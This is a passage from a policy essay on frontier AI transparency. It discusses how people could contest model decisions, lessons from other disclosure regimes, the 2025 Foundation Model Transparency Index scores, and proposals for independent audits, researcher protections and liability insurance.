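The borrower needs someone to run the model again with the missed payment removed, and seeing the model's weights would not help her. Frontier models can give different answers to the same question, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose an expert runs each version of the file 100 times, and the model approves the recorded file 8 times and the corrected file 91 times. The false entry is then very probably why she was refused the loan, and the expert can show this without explaining how the model works. If the model approved the recorded file 45 times, she could instead complain that her loan depended largely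 on chance.

The expert needs the version of the model that rejected the applicant. If the lender didn't log which version it used, that version may be hard to identify, because at least six of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues studied had not published how they number and retire versions. Even a lender with good logs depends on the developer to keep the version available for as long as people can appeal. Showing that the model treats whole groups unfairly would take more work, as it did in Rotterdam.

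The hospital can experiment with the public version of the model, which Uber's drivers could not do with the company's fraud software. But those experiments don't show what the developer found in its own tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

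The hospital also can't test a model that the developer uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, partly in public documents and partly in private reports to regulators. The private reports would help the hospital only if a regulator acted on them.

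If hackers later used the model to shut down the hospital, the hospital would have losses to sue over, and its position would be more like the borrower's. It would still need records showing that the hackers had used this model and that better safeguards would have stopped them. The developer would probably hold most of those records, so a court would have to order it to disclose them. But compensation is a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

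Writers whose books were used to train a model fall between the two examples because they have no decision to contest but do own a copyright. In 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit brought by such writers, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A California law already requires developers to say whether their training data include copyrighted material, but a writer needs to know whether the data include her book. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires a specification gap. A tool that let her search the training data for a given book would be more useful to her.

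Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits are one reason developers reveal so little about their data. A company stands to lose more by volunteering facts that are more useful to potential claimants, so the disclosures that matter most for contesting a system are probably the least likely to be made without a legal order.

### When publication changes behaviour

Laws required companies to publish information about risks long before frontier AI existed. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American disclosure systems and described them as a cycle. A law makes an organisation publish something, readers notice it and change what they do, and the organisation notices their response and changes what it does. The cycle can break at any step.

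Even a completed cycle may not achieve what lawmakers wanted. If shoppers use nutrition labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels change what people buy but don't reduce heart disease. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure generally works only if it fits into the routines readers and organisations already use to make decisions.

Los Angeles made restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, where customers see it just before deciding whether to eat there. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Later research has disputed a reported fall in hospital admissions. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that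 such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive.

The restaurant example is a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk. A diner protects herself by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but someone who switches from a careless developer's chatbot to a careful developer's is just as exposed to a cyberattack that uses the careless developer's model. She might switch out of principle, but she has little self-interested reason to read the safety report.

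Mortgage lending offers a closer comparison. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish figures on their lending, which now cover applicants' race, gender and income and the area where they live. Advocacy groups acted as intermediaries, using the figures to put pressure on particular banks. Regulators considered the figures when a bank applied for a merger, which they could refuse. Researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. Frontier AI laws have produced some intermediaries, but developers can release a model without approval from the authorities that receive their reports.

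### The best case for publication alone

Companies sometimes change before anybody has read what they publish. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before their first figures came out. Food companies introduced healthier products before nutrition labels became compulsory. Publication can also help people inside a company argue for changes, such as safety managers who have long asked for improvements and can now point to the risk of embarrassment.

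A frontier developer that has to publish its test results might run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or fix a weakness before publishing, even if no regulator or claimant does anything. These improvements don't appear in court records, so anyone who judges disclosure only by lawsuits will underestimate its benefits. Publication is also cheap, and it reaches experts whom a regulator wouldn't have thought to consult.

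There is a little evidence of something similar in AI. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies they studied described their security measures, and credited some of the new disclosures to their own requests. The two groups of companies differ, and describing security measures doesn't prove that the measures work, but the comparison suggests that simply asking companies for information can lead them to disclose it.

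The pollution example also shows a weakness of relying on publication. Manufacturers calculated their own figures, and some of the reductions they reported came from new estimating techniques or definitions. In Los Angeles, by contrast, government inspectors awarded the grades. A frontier developer that tests its own model and writes its own report is in much the same position as the manufacturers.

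### The limits of looking inside

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question whether seeing inside a system is enough to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to the earlier cases. Disclosure does little to change an organisation that doesn't mind being shamed. Engineers with full access to an image recognition system may be unable to say why it mislabels people. Even complete code and data show a system only at one moment, and the system may soon change. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining how the software, the people who run it and the institutions around it work together.

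Their argument is much stronger for frontier models than for Spain's BOSCO, whose code a reader could compare with the law. A model's danger to the hospital depends on who can use it, what tools it can control and whether anyone monitors it, and an expert could not learn any of this from the weights.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what AI companies publish is the index by Wan and colleagues, academics mostly from Stanford and other American universities. The latest edition came out in December 2025, just before California's frontier AI law took effect. The index awards one point for each of 100 items: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

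The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
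|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The two averages can't be compared directly, because only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new, the researchers made several others stricter, and the set of companies changed. But some companies did withdraw information. OpenAI, for instance, named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

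The scores partly measure how willing companies were to take part. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because the companies' reports included facts that no outsider could have found. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Incentives may still matter, since the three top-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask how a supplier built its model.

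A high score is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models had cost $10 million to build, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. Every item counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing a risk evaluation. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

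The index can't show whether companies are accountable. A company earns a point by publishing a specific enough statement, whether or not the statement is true or anyone has used it to change the company's conduct. Earlier editions included items on whether companies justified their enforcement of usage rules and let users appeal. The 2025 edition replaced those items with others, including one on how often companies enforce the rules. When an AI company suspends a user's account, the user is in a similar position to a deactivated Uber driver, but the index no longer records whether users can contest a suspension.

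### Audits, outside testing and liability

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. The auditors would check a developer's safety claims against its internal records, interview staff, and look at the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally. This resembles the Vienna court's use of an expert to examine a credit score, and it answers much of the trade secret objection, because the public wouldn't need to see the secrets. It would also help the hospital, which couldn't tell from a summary whether the tests were any good.

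Such checks are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because the frameworks are new and no standardised audits exist. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and the best current practice matches the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer changes the model.

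Auditors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise them. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, but that isn't a reason to reject the idea. Somebody also has to decide what happens when a developer fails an audit, because developers can ignore an audit that only recommends improvements.

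Outside researchers can test some things without an auditor's access, as long as the developer doesn't sue them or close their accounts, so Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Incident reports would add information about what went wrong, which a framework written in advance can't contain. Protection for whistleblowers matters most where only employees know the truth, for example if managers removed a bad result from a safety report. Unlike the plaintiffs in Idaho, the hospital has no lawsuit in which it could question anyone under oath.

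Liability would give developers a reason to act on what they know, even if nobody reads their reports. It could also make insurers into intermediaries with money at stake. An insurer that would have to pay for a cyberattack would want to see the developer's tests before setting a price, and could charge more or refuse cover if the developer withheld them. But some insurers are asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover. A developer that wanted government contracts would then have to satisfy its insurer, much as a bank that wanted to merge had to satisfy its regulator.
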